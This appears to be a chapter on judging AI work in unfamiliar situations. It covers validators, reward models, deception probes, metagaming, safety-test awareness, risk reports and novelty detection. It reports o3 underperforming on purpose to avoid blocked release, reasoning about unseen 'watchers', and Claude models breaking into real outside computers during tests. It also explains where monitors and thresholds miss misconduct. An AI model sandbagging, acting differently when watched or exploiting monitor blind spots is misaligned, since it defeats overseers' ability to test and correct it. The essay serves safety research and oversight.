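Ten out of 91 is not directly comparable with the 31% on the exam, because reviewers settled the easy cases first, and it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. The share across all the questions would be 44% if all 53 remaining questions had a correct answer among those accepted, and 7% if none did. The exam figure lies inside that range, so the human reviews neither confirm nor refute it.

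Much less is known about the answers that the validator rejected. In one small test, people reviewed four models' answers to 25 of the open questions, including the rejected ones. They agreed with the validator on 98 of 100 answers, but 97 of those agreements were rejections. The validator accepted the other three answers, and people accepted only one of them. The test suggests that the validator wasn't rejecting many good answers, though there were hardly any good answers in the sample.

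The questions and answers are now on a public website where experts can add reviews, and models rise in its ranking only when people confirm their answers. These reviews supply the missing history after the fact, one question at a time. In the meantime, the validator saves a lot of work, since reviewers only had to look at about one answer in twenty.

### From the exam to the open questions

All of this assumes that a validator that works on the exam also works on questions without answers. Nie and colleagues tested this assumption on 30 Stack Exchange questions that had passed similar filters but had accepted answers. The validators' accuracy followed much the same pattern as on the exam. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and people had managed to answer every question in it, which is the most important difference from the 500.

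Even if the validator behaved identically on both sets, its acceptances would mean less on the open questions, because fewer answers there are right. This is the base rate problem from malware detection again. With o3's three stages, an acceptance multiplies the odds by about 3:

| Share of all answers that are right | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 13%, as on the exam | 31% |
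| 4% | 11% |
| 1% | 3% |

So a drop from 31% to 11% could occur without any change in the validator, if about 4% of the answers were right.

But the validator seems to have behaved differently on the open questions. On the exam, it accepted 11% of wrong answers. At that rate, it would have accepted at least about 11% of each model's answers to the open questions, even if they were all wrong. Seven of the eight models were below that. Four of them had also supplied answers on the exam, and those four averaged 5%. The validator therefore accepted wrong answers at no more than about half the rate it had on the exam.

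This error is in the safe direction, but it also means that the exam figure for right answers can't be trusted, because a validator that has become stricter for unknown reasons may be rejecting more right answers too. One plausible reason is that the two sets call for different kinds of answers. Many of the open questions in mathematics require a full proof, and some of those about science fiction ask which book a half-remembered plot belongs to. A validator can find more to object to in a long proof than in a short exam answer, and very little in a book title.

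The judge, o3, may still have favoured answers from its own model family, OpenAI's o-series, on unfamiliar questions, although it had largely stopped doing so on the exam. Among the answers that people could confirm as right or wrong, 7 of 85 from the o-series were right, compared with 4 of 21 from other models. This is what one would expect if o3 gave o-series answers extra credit, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

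### Judging with and without a reference answer

Grading an answer is much easier when the judge has a reference answer to compare it with. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a language model receives the question, the reference and the candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. The judge is supposed to defer to the reference even when it would have answered differently. The paper examines failures caused by the judge's own knowledge, so providing a reference doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow it.

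*VerifyBench* (2025) tests judges with and without a reference answer. Without one, the judge gets a maths problem and a finished solution, and must analyse them before answering "yes" or "no". To decide, it must either solve the problem itself or find a mistake in the solution.

The two methods tend to fail in opposite directions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), citing work by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, reports that judges without a reference give wrong answers too much credit. This fits the exam results, where simple requests led the validators to accept between 45% and 89% of wrong answers. Judges with a reference can reject correct answers that it leaves out. If the question is "Name a river in France" and the reference says "the Loire", a judge may mark "the Rhône" as wrong. An answer can also be correct but less precise than the reference. The paper notes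 that averaging several judges doesn't help when they all make the same mistake.

A reference written for an old task may not cover a new solution to a new task, so a supervisor who has only one accepted method on file could reject a better one.

Nie and colleagues found that models that are better at solving problems are generally better at judging other solutions to them, with exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more exam questions correctly than o3, but o3 judged more answers correctly when both received simple requests. With the three-stage method, 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts were correct, compared with 34% of o3-mini's, although o3-mini was the better solver.

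The second exception is weaker than it looks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected most answers and o3-mini accepted most, and when nearly all answers are wrong, a judge can score high by rejecting most of them. The published figures imply that acceptance by Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.1, and acceptance by o3-mini by about 1.3, so neither could really tell right answers from wrong ones. Part of the apparent gap between solving and judging may therefore be a difference in strictness, and a developer choosing a judge should check its accuracy on right and wrong answers separately.

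### Unfamiliar games

A task can be new to the AI and still be easy to grade. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a series of moves, without help from language or outside knowledge (Chollet, 2026). The grader still has all the usual cues, even though the AI has no precedent to follow. The game registers whether the player has completed a level, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games for comparison.

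When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the best AI systems scored below 1%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%.

Some of this rise came from changes in how the models took the test. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that it was puzzled by how badly GPT-5.6 Sol did at 2D puzzle games, since the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long histories instead of losing them. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game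 in which no leading model had got past the first.

ARC Prize now reports two kinds of score. In its standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it can use the memory features its developer designed for it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives recent standard scores, which are much lower:

| Model | Standard set-up | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
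| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The ranking of the models also changes. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead in the standard set-up but behind GPT-6.2 in the other column. A low score on a new kind of task can therefore result from a fault in the test, and graders are most likely to miss this when they have little experience with the task. Here, a developer with a strong interest in a better score found the problem within a few months. It is less clear who would look for the fault if a badly designed safety test made a model look harmless.

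The results are still strong evidence of skill. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, with people who completed the same levels. With its developer's memory features, the model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote its own shorthand for the rules of each game and used it to plan ahead. A supervisor can no longer assume that a leading model will do a task badly just because the task is new to it.

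The score measures levels completed and moves used, not how a model would behave on a new task, so a model that respects limits can get the same score as one that ignores them. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Its only remark on conduct is a footnote about a separate experiment in which GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs inside a sealed-off environment. ARC Prize saw no evidence that the model tried to break out. This is somewhat reassuring, though the model probably had little to gain from breaking out. Skill at these games might also make supervision harder, since a model that quickly works out a game's hidden rules can presumably work out what an unfamiliar check rewards.

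Faisal reports that the next version, planned for early 2027, will require models to come up with new ideas. If it does, its designers may have to give up some of the automatic grading, because a game can detect when a level is completed, but somebody has to judge whether an idea is new and good.

### When solving a problem stops showing understanding

A cue can also become less reliable even though graders can still see it. Reviewers for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, used to be able to assume that people who solved an important open problem understood it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, written for the 2027 conference, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve such problems, or make progress on them, without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares.

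Goldman's likelihood ratio measures how strongly a solution to a famous problem indicates that its author understood the problem. Suppose that 1 in 50 researchers who understood the problem used to solve it, and 1 in 50,000 of those who didn't. A solution therefore multiplied the odds that its author understood the problem by 1,000. If an AI can solve it for anyone who asks, the two shares become equal and the ratio falls to 1. The proof may be just as correct as before, and computers can check some proofs, but it is no longer evidence that its author understood the problem.

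STOC's organisers care about this partly because the talks are supposed to help researchers learn from each other, which doesn't work if speakers can't answer basic questions about their own papers. They also worry about the number of submissions. The previous two conferences each received about 800, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. They think average quality will fall too, because authors from outside the field don't know how high the bar is and so won't hold back weaker papers.

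STOC's organisers call their new rules experiments. The *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose any substantial use, and all listed authors must be human. Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Even so, the public list on STOC's website has 1,665 papers, about twice the usual number.

Submissions are now public and carry the authors' names. The organisers want authors to stand behind their work, and publishing the papers lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. Names also make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. But names bring back a history cue that can distort judgement, as the laureate's name did in the experiment by Huber and colleagues. A well-known name may also be a weaker sign of understanding than it used to be, for the same reason that a solved problem is now a weaker sign.

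The most direct replacement for the lost cue is a video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* calls for 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, why the results are interesting, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides and the talk, but a human author must give it. The video can't add new claims or fill gaps in the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. STOC treats a paper submitted without a video as withdrawn.

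A talk like this is a content cue about the authors, and a first-time author can supply it as easily as a famous one. But it is also fairly easy to fake. Someone could have an AI write a clear script and then rehearse it, and nobody can ask questions during a recording. The organisers expect questions to be where authors who don't understand the work fail. A live conversation would be a much better test, but half an hour for each of the 1,665 papers would take more than 800 hours.

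## Reward models, monitors and safety tests in unfamiliar situations

An unfamiliar task makes an AI's work harder to judge, and it can also change how the AI behaves. A check can misjudge an AI that behaves as well as ever, and an AI can misbehave in front of a check that still works. The difference matters because a supervisor would repair the check in one case and retrain or restrict the AI in the other. All four combinations have occurred:

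- **Both hold up.** In ARC Prize's tests with unfamiliar puzzle games, the automatic grading still worked and GPT-6 Astra made no apparent attempt to escape its environment.
- **Only the check fails.** Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a monitor that questions an agent about its conduct after every action. In long tasks, broadly worded questions led to false alarms about innocent actions.
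- **Only the AI fails.** OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a test in which the company's o3 model learned that a high score would block its release. The test caught the model misbehaving in 10.8% of samples, typically by answering badly on purpose.
- **Both fail.** Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems belonging to outsiders. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of them.

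The models' instructions in those security tests described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. They were presumably supposed to break into computers, so they may have done only what they would do in an ordinary security test, but it was unacceptable here because the computers were real.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Staff found a fourth, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for direct signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar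 severity.

### Reward models outside their training domains

A reward model learns from examples in some domains, and developers may then use its scores in others. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, measured how training in one domain affects accuracy elsewhere. Their reward model reads a request and two responses, writes a critique and picks the better response, so guessing would be right half of the time. They added training domains one after another:

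| Training so far | Accuracy on safety | Accuracy on maths | Accuracy on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Maths | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Maths and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Maths, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Training on maths raised the model's accuracy on code by almost 5 points before it had trained on any code, and lowered its accuracy on safety by 3 points. Judging a program or a proof involves following steps and looking for an error, whereas judging a refusal depends on what the user intends. A developer who tested the maths-trained model only on code would have concluded that it generalises well.

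Su and colleagues explain such trade-offs by the directions in which training pushes the model. For each domain, let g be the list of slopes of the error with respect to the model's internal numbers. A small training step on maths changes the error on safety by roughly

−(step size) × (g for safety · g for maths)

where the dot is the same dot product that recommenders use. Suppose the model has only two internal numbers, and the slopes are (3, 2) for maths, (2, 1) for code and (1, −2) for safety. The product of maths and code is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, so the error on code falls. The product of maths and safety is −1, so the error on safety rises. Nobody can calculate this for a domain without examples, which is the usual position with a novel case.

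As a remedy, Su and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each of three domains, then had a single student model learn from the specialist that matched each example. The student's average score was about 5% higher than that of a model trained on all three domains at once. Other domains have no specialist, so the student depends there on whatever carries over from these three.

A monitor can work much better on an unfamiliar model than on an unfamiliar kind of task. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tests a monitor that predicts from the record of an agent's run whether the run will succeed. For agents based on models it had trained on, its AUC was about 0.86. For an unfamiliar model, its AUC averaged 0.795 after training on one other model's runs and 0.835 after training on two. But on unfamiliar sets of tasks, it did no better than an untrained monitor, and in some cases worse. Training on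 more task sets didn't help. A developer who checks only that a monitor works on next year's model could therefore miss the bigger risk that the model will be doing different kinds of tasks.

### MemReward's predictions from similar questions

MemReward is a check built almost entirely on peer outcomes. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemReward*, wanted to train language models on questions when only a fifth of the questions had reference answers. The method works as follows:

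1. A language model writes several answers to each question that has a reference answer, and the software marks them right or wrong.
2. The software links each of these questions to the seven most similar ones, and to the reasoning and answers that the model wrote for it.
3. A neural network learns to predict from these links which answers are right.
4. In later training, the software links each question without a reference answer to its seven closest predecessors. The network then gives each new answer a reward of 1 or 0.

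The table shows the average scores of two small language models. Luo and colleagues trained the reward predictor on ten familiar sets of questions and held out three others.

| Language model and questions | Trained on the labelled fifth only | Predicted rewards for the rest | Real rewards for everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, familiar sets | 62.7 | 68.1 | 70.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, held-out sets | 58.8 | 62.8 | 63.6 |
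| 3 billion parameters, familiar sets | 75.7 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| 3 billion parameters, held-out sets | 64.4 | 67.0 | 67.2 |

On the held-out sets, predicted rewards came within 0.75 and 0.23 points of the real rewards. These gaps are smaller than those on familiar sets, which would be surprising if the held-out questions were really new.

The three held-out sets weren't very new to the predictor. NuminaMath consists of competition maths problems, and the predictor had already learned from MATH, another collection of competition problems. The other two test common sense about social situations and everyday objects, and the familiar sets included common-sense questions and elementary science. Most of the held-out items therefore probably had close peers in the familiar sets.

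The final scores are also a weak test of the predictions. In one experiment with the smaller model, Luo and colleagues reversed each predicted reward with a probability of 50%, which made the predictions random. The average score fell by only 1.0 point. Predicted rewards had raised the score on familiar sets by 5.4 points, so about four fifths of that gain apparently didn't depend on the predictions being right. The real rewards on the labelled fifth and practice on a wider range of questions may explain some of it.

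Errors that consistently favour wrong answers are much more harmful than random ones. The training method compares eight answers to the same question and gives each an advantage,

A = (R − average R) ÷ standard deviation of R

where R is the answer's reward. If three of the eight are right and the rewards are accurate, each right answer gets about +1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8, and the model shifts towards the right ones. If the predictor mistakenly gives all eight a reward of 1, every R equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question, which is fairly harmless. If it rewards the five wrong answers instead, the model learns to produce them. When Luo and colleagues reversed 70% of the predictions, the score fell by 10 points, and at 90% it fell by 21.

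Unfamiliar questions seem more likely to cause consistent errors than random ones, because a wrong method may closely resemble one that worked on earlier questions. Luo and colleagues tested only random errors. They list consistent bias and models that learn to exploit the predictor as topics for future work.

More direct measurements suggest that the predictor learns something general. On new questions from the familiar sets, its AUC was 0.92 overall, but only 0.72 on one set of programming problems. A version trained only on question answering was 13 percentage points more accurate on maths than a network that didn't use similar questions, and a version trained only on maths gained 7 points on question answering. The predictor also uses the reasoning and the answer, so its output doesn't depend only on the results for similar questions. For one question, where the similar questions had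 between zero and five right answers out of eight, it correctly sorted all eight new answers.

### Monitors and unfamiliar misconduct

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes text. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the numbers that make up this activity and converts it into a probability. Probes need far less compute than a second language model that reads everything an agent does, and they may detect things that the agent's text doesn't show.

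Hollinsworth and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a monitor can recognise misconduct unlike its training examples. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the speaking model had good reason to believe was false. Most were short, artificial conversations in which an assistant answered a question and then said whether its answer was honest. They then tested the probes on long tasks in which an agent used software tools, sometimes with secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task.

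To connect the two settings, the researchers insert a question after each of the agent's actions, such as whether it did anything the user hadn't asked for. They supply the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and compare the probe's scores. The false answer should score as more deceptive, which means "No" if the agent has just worked on the side task and "Yes" if it has only done its assigned work.

The best probe had an AUC of 98.7% on a set of 14 scenarios called SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, which has 628 main tasks. The best language-model monitors that saw only the agent's actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%. Accuracy on SHADE-Arena rose as the researchers added training conversations, even though none of them resembled its tasks.

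The probes also worked when the text alone couldn't show whether a model was lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though one of them had it. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 99.5%. At its usual threshold, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

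These results are encouraging, but they depend on the agent knowing that its statement is false. An agent that has learned the wrong aim and sincerely believes it followed the user's wishes is not lying, so the probe may have nothing to detect. The agents in the tool-using tests were also explicitly instructed to misbehave, which may make their misconduct easier to detect than misconduct that an agent drifts into. On BashArena, the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid false alarms, so the monitor's operator needed some idea of what to look for.

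In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about unfamiliar forms of deception. Using simple probes, they found that one probe for all types of deception improved the AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type would have improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which threats they face and train probes to match. This is sensible for known threats, but nobody can match a probe to a type of deception that hasn't occurred yet. The two papers' results are probably compatible, since Hollinsworth and colleagues used larger probes and much more varied data, partly because earlier work had shown how varied deception is.

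A high AUC can also hide poor performance at the thresholds an operator would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified statements by agents. With the threshold set to flag 2% of innocent turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. Even 2% per turn is a high rate, because a run has many turns. If false alarms are independent, an honest run of 20 turns has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of at least one false alarm.

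The threshold can also fail in unfamiliar cases, because operators set it using familiar ones. If innocent actions in a new kind of work score slightly higher than before, the monitor may flag far more than 2% of them while still ranking bad actions above innocent ones almost perfectly. The AUC would not reveal this because it measures only the ranking.

### Behaviour that changes in new situations

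In goal misgeneralisation, an AI pursues an unintended aim that fitted its training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example from the video game CoinRun. The researchers trained an agent to run and jump through levels and collect a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but it used these skills to pursue the wrong aim. Putting the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

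In CoinRun, the game correctly withheld the reward when the agent ran to the end of the level and missed the coin. The same habit would be dangerous in an AI whose supervisors also judged success by where it ended up.

Current language models are very different from that agent, but OpenAI's results on o3 show that safety training still carries over unevenly. The company compared a version of the model from before its safety training with the released version. In one scenario, the model keeps safety records and is pressured to falsify readings that exceed a limit. Misbehaviour in that scenario fell from 95.2% of samples to 0.7%. In the scenario where a high score blocks release, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, an increase that testing only the record-keeping scenario would have missed.

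People can usually check an AI's work on easy tasks, so it matters whether training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. Ability often does carry over. Hase and colleagues found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Easy questions are also cheaper to label, and their labels contain fewer mistakes. The probes that were trained on short conversations and then worked on long agent tasks show that monitors can generalize in a similar way.

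Good conduct may carry over less well than ability, because hard tasks create temptations that easy ones don't. An agent that can solve every programming task in its training never has to choose between admitting failure and pretending to have succeeded. "Report success" and "report truthfully" earn the same reward in that training, just as "go right" and "get the coin" did in CoinRun. One of OpenAI's scenarios tests this by giving the model an impossible programming task and checking whether it falsely claims to have finished. Developers can include such cases in training, and the cases are easy to grade because the honest answer is known in advance, but developers have to anticipate the temptation to create them.

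### When a strange case looks like a test

An obvious way to find out how an AI behaves in unfamiliar situations is to invent some. The difficulty is that the AI may recognise the invention. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the cases a model meets is a test. Suppose also that 1 in 10 tests gives it a chance to disable its own monitoring, and that only 1 in 100,000 real cases does. When the model gets such a chance, the probability that it is in a test is

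(0.01 × 0.1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001) = 0.99

The most important situations are much rarer in real use than in tests, so a model that reasons well will suspect a test in such a situation, even though tests are rare overall. Good behaviour in the test then shows only how the model acts when it thinks someone is watching.

OpenAI studied this kind of reasoning in o3 and called it *metagaming*. The term covers any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the situation the model has been given, whether or not the model concludes that it is being tested. Even in real use, a model is metagaming if it follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying. In one example, o3 was told not to use code for a calculation, reasoned about whether anyone could tell if it did, and decided to comply because its conversation might be inspected.

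This reasoning became more common during training that was meant only to make the model more capable. Before o3 had any safety training, the share of its safety-test samples in which it wrote that it might be in a safety test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of its abilities, so o3 wasn't writing this in every kind of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, since in the scenario with falsified records metagaming increased while the amount of reasoning hardly changed.

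A comparison between two versions of one scenario suggests that incentives affect how often a model mentions being evaluated. In one version a high score blocks the model's release, and in the other a low score does. These mentions rose over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly. Pairs like this are useful because both versions look equally strange, so a difference between them has to come from the incentive.

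Safety training removed little of this reasoning in some scenarios. Metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples in the impossible programming task. It rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the scenario where a high score blocks release, and fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the scenario with falsified records, where behaviour also improved greatly. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had started to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

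The reasoning can also be hard to spot when it is written down. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be grading it, and OpenAI's staff found these terms only through extensive reading. A monitor would have missed them if it searched for words that had indicated the behaviour before, such as "test" or "evaluation".

Metagaming was rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its programming agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. But real use consists mostly of ordinary requests, so these rates are weak evidence of how a model would interpret a real emergency. It might treat the emergency as a test and behave especially well, or it might assume that nothing is at stake. The second possibility is a serious worry because, in security tests, Claude models attacked real computers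 that their instructions described as simulated.

One proposed remedy is to widen the training set, so that fewer important situations are new. Developers would train models on decisions such as whether to evade human control or what to do with unexpected power, varying the setting, length and details. The success of moving the coin in CoinRun supports this use of variety. The approach works best for cases between the training examples. An agent that has learned to ask before spending £10 and £1,000 will probably also ask before spending £100. It is less clear that it will ask before spending £10 million or giving itself new permissions.

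Critics answer that invented scenarios about seizing power look invented, so a model may learn to behave well in situations that resemble tests. OpenAI's findings partly support this objection. A model can pass safety training by working out what the exercise rewards, and when it guesses wrong, training may correct the guess more easily than it changes the motive. Training on real incidents would make the scenarios more realistic, but developers only have the incidents they caught, so it could repeatedly favour models whose misconduct goes unnoticed.

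Varied tests that look like ordinary work seem more promising than many dramatic ones. An agent can face a choice between honesty and a good result in a routine spreadsheet task, with no sign that it is being tested. These tests would still leave out decisions that are unusual by nature, such as whether to accept control of a government's computers, because realistic detail can't make them routine.

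### A verdict of low risk that rests on limited ability

If tests can't show how a model would behave in a new situation, its developer can still argue that the model is too weak to do much harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines this argument with several others. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be at least somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. The case against hidden misalignment again rests partly on Anthropic's experience with its earlier models.

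In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR thought the risk from the models covered, which Anthropic had by July 2026, was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and safety training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that made the company's monitoring look weaker than it does in the public version.

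Such a verdict doesn't extend to a stronger model, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires that a model has dangerous aims, that it is able to carry them out, and that nobody stops it. If the probabilities are 5%, 1% and 50%, each given the ones before it, the total risk is

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00025

or 1 in 4,000. If a successor has a 50% chance of being able to carry out such aims, and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 0.0125, or 1 in 80. The verdict on the first model was correct, but the factor that kept the risk low is the one that developers are working to increase. The other two might get worse as well, since a more capable model may be better at recognising tests and avoiding monitors.

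The margin may already have been small for at least one kind of ability. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for it. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to such research were also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale. A developer who relies on a model's limited abilities for safety therefore needs to measure them again for every new model, with tests that the new model can still fail.

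In an earlier review of Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage, METR (2026) relied partly on the model's track record of weeks of public use without a major incident. A successor has no such record when its developer first decides whether to use it internally. The record of Opus 4.6 was also less complete than it seemed, because the fourth break-in that Anthropic found in August had involved an early version of the model in January. The break-in happened in a security test and not in public use, so METR's observation was still accurate, but nobody inside or outside Anthropic knew about the incident when METR wrote its review.

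## Recognising a new case and building a record for it

Before a supervisor can build a record for a new kind of case, something has to show that the case is new. Everyone knows that a newly released model is new, but novelty is often harder to notice. For example, the Bitcoin transactions that followed the dark market's closure had every field filled in, and the classifiers scored them as usual.

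### Scoring how unfamiliar a case is

A novelty detector scores how much a case differs from familiar ones and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detectors use a classifier's own confidence, on the theory that it will be unsure about things it has never seen. It often isn't, so many detectors measure distance from the familiar cases instead. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

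distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of measurements for the new case, μ is the list of their averages over familiar cases, and Σ is a table of how the measurements vary, separately and together. Suppose an agent's actions touch 10 files and make 2 network requests on average, with standard deviations of 5 and 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between the two numbers. An action with 20 files and 4 requests has a distance of 2.1. An action with 20 files and no requests also has each measurement two standard deviations from its average, but its distance is 8.9 because the two numbers usually rise together.

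A flagged case can go to a person, as Polonium's "unknown" verdict sent rare files to other methods. Ideally a check would abstain in this way whenever

probability of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of a review

If a review costs £5 and a mistake costs £1,000, the check should abstain whenever it has more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong. But the check's estimate of that chance is based on familiar cases, so it may be very inaccurate for a novel one. A high novelty score is therefore a separate reason to abstain, even when the estimate is low.

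Recent tests on photographs show how often detectors miss novelty. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, used ImageNet, a collection of photos sorted into 1,000 classes. They found 655 photos that people had filed under one of these classes by mistake and that really belong to none of them, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of the familiar photos, then counted how many novel ones it also accepted. The table gives the results for one strong classifier, using the best of 21 detectors for each set:

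| Novel photos | Share accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, an earlier set screened by hand | 16.9% |
| The hardest earlier set | 48.2% |
| The 655 misfiled photos | 65.0% |

The best detector using a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes missed 64.4% of novel photos. If 100 of every 10,000 photos were novel, it would flag about 36 of them, along with 495 familiar ones.

The misfiled photos are an extreme test because human checkers had already mistaken each of them for something familiar. They may still be a better guide to oversight than the plants, since the new cases a supervisor most needs to catch include harmful actions that look routine.

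Models that match photos to written names did better when they also had a list of names from outside the 1,000 classes. With a list of close relatives of each class, written by a language model, the best model accepted 51.3% of the novel photos. It accepted only 6.0% when the researchers supplied the correct names of the novel objects. The model could evidently distinguish the objects once it had their names, but people can't supply names for objects they haven't thought of.

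People find this difficult too. The 655 photos came from a pool of 2,597 that earlier annotators had not assigned to any class. Trained annotators went through the pool again using image searches and AI-written descriptions. They found a familiar object in 962 of the photos and couldn't settle on a label for another 980.

### Limits on detecting the unfamiliar

Better engineering can't remove all of the difficulty. If a familiar case and a novel one look exactly alike, any detector must give both the same score. The command "delete the temporary folder" may be routine maintenance or the first step of a new kind of attack, and no detector can distinguish the two from the text alone.

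Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and novel cases never look alike. They call detection learnable if, whatever the novel cases are, the detector's error approaches that of the best detector of its type as the training data grow.

Suppose familiar cases always measure between 4 and 6 on some scale, and a detector can flag either everything above a cut-off or everything below one. A perfect detector would flag everything above 6 if all novel cases measure more than 6, and everything below 4 if they all measure less than 4. The training data contain only familiar cases, so they are identical in both situations, and whichever rule the detector learns will fail completely in one of them.

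A detector that could flag both sides would solve this example, but more flexible detectors have versions of the same problem. Fang and colleagues proved that, even when familiar and new cases don't overlap, a standard type of neural network can learn to detect new ones only if the number of possible inputs is finite. (A computer's inputs are finite, but there are so many that this helps little.) They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

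Their results are more favourable when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style, which fits the low error rate on plants. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) also shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. The theorems therefore mean that a detector's good results on one kind of novelty don't guarantee good results on another, but they don't show that detectors are useless.

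### Familiar behaviour from an unusual process

An AI's output can look normal even though something unusual inside the model produced it. An image classifier might answer "aeroplane" because it detected wings, or because someone trained it to give that answer whenever a small checkerboard appears in the corner. This kind of hidden trigger is called a *backdoor*. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to flag outputs caused by such triggers without a full explanation of how the model works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) credits the idea to Christiano.

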